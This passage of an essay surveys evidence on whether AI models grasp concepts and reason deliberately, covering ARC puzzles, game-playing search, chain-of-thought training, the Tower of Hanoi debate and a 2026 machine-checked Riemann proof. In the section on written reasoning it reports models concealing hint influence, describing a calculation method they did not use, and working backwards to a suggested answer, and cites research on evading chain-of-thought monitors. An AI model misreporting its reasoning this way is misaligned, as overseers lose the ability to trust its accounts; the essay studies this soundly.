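| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 28% | 6% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 19% | 7% | 39% |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73% | 7% |

The figure for people rises to about 9% if answers with missing or unclear rules are excluded. The picture percentages for Gemini and Claude are based on only about 30 correct answers each.

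Many of the unintended rules used the digits. In one puzzle like the example above, where the answer was the middle colour, Claude found the least frequent numbers and returned the second smallest, which was correct. In another, where the task was to remove the top and bottom objects, Gemini sorted the objects by size and then by colour number, and removed the first two. That rule fitted all the examples but failed on the test.

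The comparison with people is not quite fair, because a person who saw only rows of digits might use the same tricks. Beger and colleagues concede this, but reply that others had taken high scores on the digit version as evidence of humanlike abstraction. Their study undermines that inference. However, o3 stated the intended rule for most of the puzzles it solved, so the study does not show that the models can't form the intended concepts. A stated rule does not prove how the model reached its answer, although the rule and the answer agreed in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

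Accuracy can underestimate a model's grasp of a concept as well as overestimate it. When the puzzles were shown as pictures, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the items but produced the right grid for only 29%, and the gap was larger for Gemini. The models often misread the picture, for example by getting the size of the grid wrong.

These models are from 2025. To test newer ones, Mitchell's group applied the Potemkin idea to ARC. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, asked models to use the rule of each puzzle in five ways:

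- write it as a computer program
- judge whether other pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work back from an output to a possible input

Five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved between 63% and 89% of the ordinary ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of them. On 50 puzzles that the researchers wrote themselves, the models passed all five tests on 1% to 8%.

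Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass five tests instead of one. If a model passes each test 90% of the time, and the results are independent, it passes all five only 59% of the time. To account for this, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test. When they gave it the five different tests once each, it failed at least one in 25.5% of trials. When they gave it a single type of test five times, it failed at least once in 20.2%. On these puzzles, most of the failures look like ordinary unreliability, and only about five percentage points come from asking for a different use of the rule.

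Beger, Yi and Mitchell also point out that when a model had written a correct program, its wrong answers on the other tests usually contradicted that program. This adds little, because a wrong answer will nearly always contradict a correct program. More seriously, they give no human results for the five tests. They kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three team members could solve it in the ordinary way, so many people might also fail some of the five tests.

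Models were also unreliable on the new puzzles by Mondorf and colleagues, which have ten test grids each instead of the usual few. The best model in the study, Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one grid right in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. A solver who has the right rule and applies it carefully should get all ten. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a much smaller network only on these puzzles. It got 18% of the test grids right after three examples of each rule and 77% after 24. The reviewers had judged three examples to be enough, so the network did badly by Chollet's standard of efficient learning.

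Mondorf and colleagues also recorded the activations of Qwen3.5-27B after it had read the examples. They compared the activations for a puzzle with those for two others, one that used the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and one that used a different operation. In the layer where the pattern was clearest, the activations for the puzzle with the same operation were closer 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This barely changed when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. Grouping by the benchmark's own concepts, such as "inside and outside", was weaker, at 64.5%.

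The network therefore seems to have categories that depend little on how a puzzle looks, as Constantin's definition of a concept requires, though they are not quite the categories the designers had in mind. The researchers have not yet altered the activations to test whether the model uses these categories to solve the puzzles.

### Moving goalposts and training for the test

People who expect fast progress complain that sceptics redefine understanding whenever AI systems pass a test. The history of the ARC series gives this complaint some support. ARC-AGI-2 followed within months of o3's success on the first version. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize guessed that people would continue to need fewer actions than AI systems, and Astra's results proved this wrong within six months. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra a general intelligence.

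But ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, so it did not change the terms afterwards. It also published its failed guess. Greg Kamradt, an ARC Prize leader whom OpenAI quotes on its launch page, called Astra's performance "a meaningful step change". The complaint applies better to anyone who once treated ARC as a test of abstraction and now says that it never was one. It doesn't apply to the demand that a model be able to use a rule in more than one way, since Constantin asked for something similar in 2017.

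Sceptics complain in turn that developers train for each test, and there is good evidence for this too. PotARCin cites reports that OpenAI and Anthropic trained o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-1's training puzzles. Those puzzles are meant for training, but using them meant that the puzzles were no longer unfamiliar. The foundation's report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), concedes that models can overfit even to carefully made fixed puzzles once training data targets them. Such training probably caused GPT-5.2's drop when symbols replaced the digits.

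Both complaints can be true at once, and the evidence fully supports neither. GPT-5.2 kept most of its score on the original puzzles when the symbols changed, so training for the format cannot explain most of that score. Such training could explain more of the rise on ARC-AGI-3, since developers had six months to train on similar games, but the scores do not show whether they did. Astra's notes and programs make pure memorisation unlikely, but practice on many similar games could have taught it how to approach a new one. A person who has played many puzzle games also learns a new one faster, and we would normally say that person understands games better.

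Scores on each new version started near zero, even though models had done well on the one before, partly because the designers set out to make puzzles that current systems fail. These low first scores are therefore weaker evidence than they seem for the sceptics' claim that nothing general had improved. A more informative test would use new puzzles written without regard to what models find hard, and give them to models and people at the same time. *PotARCin* comes close to this, but it has only 50 new puzzles and lacks a proper human comparison. Mondorf and colleagues have built a generator that can produce thousands of puzzles, so researchers could now run such a test with fresh puzzles each time a new model comes out.

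## Whether networks reason deliberately

A model that finds the rule of a grid puzzle but gets some grids wrong may have the right concept but fail to apply it carefully. People apply a rule carefully by concentrating on each step. In her post of 10 October 2017, Constantin doubted that the networks of that time did anything like this.

### Effort, attention and awareness

She started from the psychologist William James, who distinguished attention that comes by itself from attention that takes effort. A fluent speaker notices a grammatical mistake without trying, whereas a beginner has to look for it. Constantin's argument about machines runs roughly like this:

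1. Networks are best at things people do without effort, such as recognising patterns and controlling movements.
2. In people, deliberate reasoning usually takes effortful attention.
3. In people, effortful attention takes awareness.
4. Present-day networks have no awareness.
5. There is therefore reason to doubt that they will be much good at reasoning.

Step 1 was a fair observation in 2017. Steps 2 and 3 are speculative when applied to machines, and Constantin admitted she didn't know whether they held in principle. Some of her evidence about people was also weak. She cited findings that a hard-to-read font makes people reason more carefully, but *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) had already pooled 17 studies and found no such effect. The larger difficulty is that a task people have to concentrate on, such as multiplying 27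 by 34, may not require anything similar from a machine, as a pocket calculator shows.

She used "awareness" to mean whatever separates ordinary sight from blindsight, a condition in which some blind people guess an object's position much better than chance while sincerely reporting that they see nothing. She thought learning systems were "always operating on blindsight".

The conclusion in step 5 can be tested, even though there is no agreed test for awareness. For practical purposes, a system reasons deliberately if it works through intermediate steps that depend on one another, and can check a step and abandon it if it doesn't help.

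### A network with a search around it

The best-known AI system that thought ahead in 2017 was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one the year before. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, describe how it divided the work. A policy network gives each legal move a probability P of being the right one, and a value network estimates who will win from a given position. A conventional program, the tree search, does the looking ahead. It builds a branching record of possible continuations by repeating four steps many thousands of times:

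1. Follow the branches from the current position s, always taking the move a with the highest Q(s, a) + u(s, a). Q is the average result so far of continuations that began with that move. The bonus u is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)), where N counts earlier visits.
2. At the end of the branch, add a new position and get the policy network's probabilities for it.
3. Estimate the result from there, half from the value network and half from a quick playout to the end of the game.
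4. Update the averages along the branch.

The bonus first directs the search to moves that the policy network favours. It shrinks with every visit, so the search stops choosing a move that looked good but keeps leading to losses. AlphaGo then plays the move that the search visited most.

This is a reasonable imitation of a person who has a hunch and then checks it. But programmers wrote the checking procedure, and Constantin did not count such procedures as reasoning. She thought classic planning algorithms follow hard-coded steps, whereas people generate the steps themselves.

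The search also accounted for much of the playing strength. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) reported that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Even without search, the network was only slightly weaker than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. AlphaGo Zero therefore fits Constantin's picture quite well, since the network supplied excellent intuition and the deliberation happened in the search, outside the network.

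### Looking ahead inside a chess network

Later work on chess makes the division less clear. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a transformer with 270 million weights on ten million games. It learned to predict, from the board alone, the scores that the chess engine Stockfish had given the moves. To play, it rated each legal move once and picked the best. Its blitz rating on the website Lichess reached 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs.

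One could call this pure recognition, with Stockfish's calculations compressed into learned responses. One weakness supports that description, because a player carrying out a plan would not need help to finish a won game. In completely won positions, the network rated many moves as almost certain to win and could drift between plans without finishing, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top moves.

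Playing strength alone doesn't show whether a network looks ahead in a single pass through its layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) therefore looked inside the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program in the style of AlphaZero. They used about 22,000 puzzles that a weaker network got wrong, so that the right move was unlikely to be obvious. For each puzzle, they slightly altered the position so that a different move was best, ran the network on both versions, and copied activations from the altered run into the original run, one square at a time. Copying the activations for the square where the player's *next* move would land did unusual damage to the choice of the present move. That square should have had no special importance if the network judged only the present board. A probe could also predict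 that next move, two turns ahead, from the network's activations with 92% accuracy.

This is good evidence because it includes an intervention as well as a probe. It covers positions with a forced line of play, where there is one clear future to represent, and it shows a short look-ahead rather than a general search. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a fixed number of operations in a row, however hard the position is, whereas a person can think for longer about a hard position.

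### Steps that the model writes itself

Reasoning models get around this limit by generating text. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and each token requires a pass through all the model's layers. That token then becomes part of the input to the next pass.

Suppose somebody shuffles five cups with a different coin under each, swapping two cups at a time. The order after each swap depends on the order before it. A model that has to answer immediately must work through all the swaps in one pass, while a model that writes down the order after every swap needs only a small update each time. Merrill and Sabharwal proved a general version of this in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). Transformers that can write out a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve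 in polynomial time. Transformers that have to answer immediately can't solve all of these problems, unless some widely held conjectures in computer science are false. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show whether training finds them.

The method also resembles James's account of human concentration. Constantin quotes James's remark that sustained attention is "a repetition of successive efforts which bring back the topic to the mind". Each pass through a language model is brief and fixed in length, and the text so far brings the topic back for the next pass.

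*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is one of the few detailed public accounts of how such a model learns. Training gives the model a problem with a known answer and has it write a group of attempts. A program gives attempt i a reward rᵢ, which depends mainly on whether the final answer is correct. Training then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

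advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes every token more likely in attempts with a positive advantage and less likely in the others. If 4 of 16 attempts are right and a right answer gets a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

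In one experiment, DeepSeek used only this training, without first showing the model worked examples of reasoning. Its share of correct answers on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The chains of thought grew much longer during training, and the model began to recheck its work and try other approaches. Nobody had coded those procedures, so Constantin's complaint about planning algorithms doesn't apply to them.

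Researchers disagree about how much of this ability is new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but when each model had many attempts, the base models solved more problems at least once. This suggests that the training mostly made the model more likely to use good lines of reasoning that it could already produce occasionally. The finding bears more on where the ability came from than on whether the model has it, since a model that reasons well more often has still become better at reasoning.

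A more serious weakness is that the reward depends only on the final answer, so a chain of reasoning that reaches the right answer through a bad step is rewarded as much as a sound one. The same problem arises when a network misreads digits but still gets the correct sum.

### The Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested how much writing out reasoning steps helps a model, using four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised gradually. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move.

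On easy versions of the puzzles, ordinary language models did at least as well as reasoning models. On harder ones the reasoning models did better, but beyond a certain size both scored zero. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, though they were well under their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. The researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to solve problems.

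Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that much of the collapse came from the test. The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, and the full list of moves for 15 discs doesn't fit. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat for three can't get six or more pairs of travellers across under the rules. The test counted a failure to solve them as a failure to reason. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, the models he tried wrote a correct one.

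The point about impossible puzzles is decisive for those puzzles. The point about length is only partly right. At ten tokens per move, a solution for ten discs takes about 10,000 tokens, which fits easily, so the limit can't explain failures at that size. An ordinary rate of slips explains more of them, because one wrong move spoils the whole answer:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of no slip if 99.9% of moves are right | If 99% are right |
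|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | below 0.01% |

A model can therefore appear to collapse while its reliability on each move stays the same. Constant reliability doesn't explain the shorter chains of thought, which look more like giving up. The models also still fall short of a careful person with a pencil, who can check each move against the rule.

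*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with these objections in mind. With impossible cases removed, a reasoning model solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, it still failed at around eight discs, even when allowed to solve the puzzle in stages. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) then reported a solution for 20 discs, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. The software gave a small language model the strategy, prompted it for one move at a time, and took votes among repeated answers. The reliability came from this software, much as AlphaGo's look-ahead came from its tree search.

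*The Illusion of Thinking* found that models in early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long routine, but this does not show that their thinking was an illusion, as the title suggests.

### Whether the written steps lead to the answer

A network could also reach an answer in a different way from the one its chain of thought describes. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. If a model chose that option only when the hint was present, the hint had evidently influenced it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In the other cases, the chain of thought gave different reasons for the answer.

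*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one group of internal features estimates the rough size of the sum while another computes the last digit. But when asked how it got 95, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. In another case, the researchers gave the model a calculation too hard for it, along with a suggested answer. The model worked backwards from that answer to find an intermediate step that would lead to it.

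The same study also gives evidence for deliberation. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for a possible rhyme, such as "rabbit", were active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a different line that ended in another rhyme. It had chosen a goal and composed the line to reach it, without writing out a plan.

A written chain is thus an incomplete record of a model's reasoning, but it can contribute to the answer. How much it matters probably depends on how hard the task is. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that a model has little freedom to hide its reasoning when it can't solve a problem without writing out the steps. The hints are different because a model needs no intermediate steps to copy an answer. Tests for deliberate reasoning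 should therefore use problems that are much too long to solve in one pass.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics has the longest such problems, and in 2026 AI systems moved from solving hard exam problems to working on open questions. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level problems with computer-checkable answers. When the benchmark came out in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on a corrected 43-problem version that Epoch AI made after finding many errors. Only final answers are graded, so some correct ones may have come from luck or unsound reasoning.

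A proof is better evidence of reasoning because it consists of the steps themselves, but somebody has to check that it proves the right statement. Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and AI companies have made several claims to have solved some of them. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) describes two claims that turned out to be less significant than they first appeared. OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems, but it had found existing solutions on the web. The company Harmonic then announced that its model Aristotle had proved problem 124, open for over 30 years, and proof-checking software confirmed the proof. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects the problems, pointed out that there were two versions and that Aristotle had proved the easier one. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, explained that Erdős had left out a condition in two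 of his papers, which made the problem follow from a known result.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to TNW. At least one AI proof from that month concerns the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the still unproved Riemann hypothesis. Human experts worked through this proof in detail, which they had not done for other recent AI proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

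The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for s > 1 and which mathematicians extend to almost all complex numbers. The points where it equals zero govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Some zeros lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the others have real part ½.

In August 2026, Anthropic still did not expect the methods its model Claude was using to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks the proof and accepts a step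 only if it follows from the basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written kernels in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. What went wrong with Erdős problem 124 could hardly have happened here, because other people wrote the formal statement. Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal statement more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches the statement in Mathlib.

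In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2026) records from his own checks that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Otherwise, an author could add the conclusion as an extra assumption. Two independently written kernels accepted the whole proof, one of them in under four minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but he posted the files so that others could repeat the checks. The Lean and Mathlib communities mention dozens of people who compiled the code and got the same result. Sutherland also notes that the claim to a wider "generalized" hypothesis covers only one family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

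Early reports repeated Alpöge's remark that the proof would fill 250,000 pages. He later said he was joking, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). On 25 November his colleagues published two shorter versions they had made with Claude, one of about 300,000 lines, meant to be readable, and a compact one of about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reported the next day that the compact version had passed every check. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

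### How far the proof counts as Claude's reasoning

This test excludes more of the usual objections at once than any earlier test in this debate. Claude can't have remembered the proof, since nobody had published one. Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician in Rome, had privately shared an incomplete draft, but it takes a completely different approach. A shortcut can't have produced the right result for the wrong reasons either, because the kernels check every step. And the proof consists of general claims about all numbers of a certain kind, the sort of claim Constantin thought nobody knew how to get from a network.

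Blind trial and error isn't a plausible explanation for the proof, because ten options at each step already give 10¹⁰⁰ possible proofs of 100 steps. Something had to propose good steps and drop bad lines of argument, but the network didn't do this alone. Lean could reject faulty steps along the way, an advantage Claude would not have in most subjects, and Alpöge chose the direction. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a news report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

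Claude seems to have directed some of the work on Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Alpöge credits Claude with choosing the length of a chain of constructions in the argument, and admits that he has not mastered some of the mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge is an Anthropic employee, and the Lean files can't confirm his account because they contain the finished proof but don't show who contributed each idea. Still, if he hadn't mastered the mathematics behind some steps, he can't have supplied them.

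It is much less clear whether the proof involves new concepts. Tao said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes him as saying after the proof appeared that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from it. Rubinstein has begun writing an explanation for human readers with the help of several AI models, but the 265-page second version still has gaps. The cut from 17 million lines to 76,000 suggests that most of the original was unnecessary. If what remains contains a compact new idea, the proof will be evidence of new concepts as well as of sustained work.

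Understanding AI also raises the possibility that such skill does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so that a model could settle the Riemann hypothesis but struggle to plan a wedding. This is a serious possibility because training reasoning models requires answers that a program can check, and no program can check whether a wedding plan is good.

### The awareness premise

Constantin speculated that awareness might be fairly simple, such as a place in the brain through which every conscious experience passes. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, is a more developed version of that idea. In this theory, many specialised processes run side by side without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them. A person with blindsight would therefore process an object's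 position without that information reaching the workspace.

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues turned the theory into four properties to look for in a machine: specialised modules, a workspace with limited capacity, broadcast of the workspace's contents to every module, and attention that lets the system consult its modules one after another. A transformer has a shared channel that all its layers read from and write to, but they saw no clear bottleneck in it that would make information compete for entry.

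Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026) have since examined whether language models have a global workspace. Such a workspace would count against step 4 of Constantin's argument if awareness means only that some information is available to the whole system while the rest stays local. It would also help explain how a model can keep a goal, such as the rhyme at the end of a line, while it works out how to reach it.

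Finding a global workspace in a language model would not show that the model experiences anything. Global neuronal workspace theory describes how information moves, and no recording of activations can settle whether experience comes with that movement in a machine. The theory is uncertain even for people, because some of its main predictions about brain activity failed when the Cogitate Consortium (2025) tested it against integrated information theory in *Adversarial Testing of Global Neuronal Workspace and Integrated Information Theories of Consciousness*.

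Constantin's conclusion can be wrong even if this question remains unsettled. If deliberate reasoning requires awareness, then either Claude was aware while it worked on the Riemann hypothesis or it did no deliberate reasoning there. Both are hard to believe on present evidence. It is easier to suppose that the requirement she observed in people doesn't apply to machines.

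## How the choice of scale shapes the curve

Tests of concepts and reasoning show what AI systems can do at a given time, but not how fast they are improving. People judge the rate of improvement by plotting scores against time and looking at the shape of the curve. That shape depends on the units of the vertical axis, which is why Constantin had to correct her January 2017 post.

### Image recognition on three scales

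Constantin had looked at results from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for a yearly competition. Programs sorted the photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. The top-5 error rate is the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. Accuracy rose sharply in 2012, when a deep learning program first won, and then seemed to her to level off.

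She accepted that accuracy has to level off near 100% and replaced it with the negative logarithm of the error rate, −ln(error). This measure rises by 0.69 every time the error rate halves, whether from 40% to 20% or from 4% to 2%. The table gives the competition's winning results on both scales, along with the average number of photographs per mistake.

| Year | Top-5 error | Accuracy | −ln(error) | Photographs per mistake |
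|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 71.8% | 1.27 | 3.5 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 74.2% | 1.35 | 3.9 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 83.6% | 1.81 | 6.1 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 88.3% | 2.15 | 8.5 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 2.70 | 14.9 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 96.4% | 3.32 | 27.8 |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 97.0% | 3.51 | 33.3 |

The other columns are all calculated from the error rate, but their curves have different shapes. In the four years after 2012, accuracy rose by 4.7, 5.0, 3.1 and 0.6 points, which looks like a slowdown. The logarithm rose by 0.34, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.19, which is roughly a straight line with a smaller rise in the last year. The number of photographs per mistake rose by 2.4, 6.4, 12.9 and 5.5, so it accelerated until 2016.

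Constantin was right to withdraw her claim, but that doesn't mean the logarithmic scale is the correct one. She preferred it because it makes steady exponential decay of the errors look like linear progress, "which seems more natural". That preference is reasonable, but the data don't require it.

The logarithm doesn't straighten every series, either. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the best error rate fell from about 0.75% in 1998 to 0.4% about five years later, then took roughly another fifteen years to reach 0.21%. The logarithm rose by about 0.63 in the first period and 0.64 in the second, which was three times as long, so progress slowed on this scale too. Constantin plotted six image benchmarks this way, and MNIST was the only one that might not have had an upward trend. The test has 10,000 digits, so the last figure amounts to 21 mistakes. A logarithmic scale has no ceiling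 at 100%, but some of those 21 digits may be illegible or wrongly labelled, which would still limit measured progress.

### Constantin's other trends

For the other tasks in her post, Constantin used whatever measure each field had already adopted.

| Task | Measure | What she found |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | Roughly a straight line, apart from a jump in 2008 that came with faster hardware |
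| Go | Elo rating | AlphaGo far ahead of earlier programs, but with much more hardware and data |
| Atari games | Score relative to a human tester | Apparently exponential, which could still be linear in Elo terms |
| Speech recognition | Share of words wrong | A jump with deep learning in 2011, then steady improvement |
| Translation | Overlap with a human translation | No clear trend |
| Analogies, question answering, paraphrase | Share of right answers | Steady improvement, with no clear boost from deep learning |

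These measures have no common unit, so the table can't show whether speech recognition improved faster than chess. In translation, the choice of measure affects whether any progress appears at all. Google's 2016 neural system scored about as well as older systems on overlap with a human translation, but people rated its translations much better than those of Google's previous system.

The straight lines for language tasks depend less on the choice of scale. Between about 30% and 70% accuracy, graphs of accuracy and of the logarithm of the odds of a right answer have nearly the same shape. The shapes differ near 0% and 100%, and scores are near one end or the other for much of the time that a benchmark is useful.

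Constantin described the results for games in two ways. She wrote near the top of the post that exponential growth in data and computing power gave exponential improvement in raw performance, and further down that exponential growth in hardware gave only linear improvement in Elo rating. Both statements can be true of the same programs because of how Elo works.

### Elo ratings and the odds of winning

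If two players have ratings A and B, the first player's expected share of the points is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

with a draw counting as half a point. The odds, E / (1 − E), are therefore 10^((A − B)/400). A player who is 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1, and one who is 800 points ahead has odds of 100 to 1.

Chess programs had gained about 50 points a year, according to the computer scientist Ed Felten in *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Since 10^(50/400) is about 1.33, each year's best program had odds of about 4 to 3 against the previous year's. The yearly factors multiply:

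| Years of steady progress | Points gained | Odds against the original program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1.33 to 1 |
| 5 | 250 | 4.2 to 1 |
| 10 | 500 | 18 to 1 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 316 to 1 |

The middle column rises in a straight line and the last column rises exponentially. Felten invented a rating called ExpElo to illustrate this. It is 10, or some other base, raised to the power of a suitably scaled Elo rating. ExpElo predicts the same results as Elo but uses the ratio of two ratings instead of their difference. Anyone can turn a straight line into an exponential curve this way, or reverse the change by taking logarithms.

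Felten still thought that chess progress was linear, because chess officials had chosen Elo long before anyone argued about AI, and because the United States Chess Federation divides players into classes that are each 200 points wide. This shows that Elo is convenient for pairing players and predicting results, but not that the step from beginner to club player is as large as the step from master to grandmaster in any other respect. One of his readers objected that games only put players in order, so any number attached to the order is arbitrary. Felten replied that many other AI tasks do have a natural measure, and gave the example of the error rate in image recognition, which was the subject of Constantin's correction a year earlier.

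He also argued that chess ratings would soon level off on either scale. If a program makes a mistake on 1% of its moves, it makes about one mistake every two games of 50 moves. Against a perfect player, it should draw the half of its games without a mistake and at worst lose the rest, so it gets at least a quarter of the points. That means odds of 1 to 3, or a deficit of about 190 rating points. A perfect player's rating can therefore be only a little higher than a nearly perfect one's. Research by Ken Regan suggested a ceiling of around 3,600, at a time when the best conventional program, Stockfish, had about 3,400 and AlphaZero perhaps 3,500.

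Chess ratings flatten because there are no better moves left to find, whereas the ImageNet curve flattens because people record the score as a percentage. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) reports that the best chess programs now make so few serious mistakes that they would draw endlessly from the normal starting position. Organisers of computer tournaments therefore start the games from positions in which one side has an advantage. This distinguishes the programs, but the rating differences then depend partly on which positions the organisers choose.

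Elo also assumes that a single number can describe a player's strength. KataGo beats professional Go players, the ring attacker beats KataGo, and a novice beats the attacker. No set of Elo ratings can fit all three results and still place professionals above the novice.

Even where the ratings fit perfectly, long odds don't have to mean a large difference in ability. Lewis imagines that Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can reliably detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, so she will be far ahead in a rating based on job offers. An employer who can only detect differences of 50% will hire them almost equally often, so their ratings will be close. Similarly, part of the rating gap between two chess programs reflects how little luck there is in chess.

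### A single index from many benchmarks

Most benchmarks are not games between models, and many pairs of models have never taken the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to compare them anyway, which became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

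- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, or discrimination, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability.
- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%.

This is a version of item response theory, which examiners use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of questions together from the pattern of right answers. Here a whole benchmark takes the place of a question. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and found the values of C, D and α that best reproduced them. Two models that took different benchmarks can still be compared if a third model took both.

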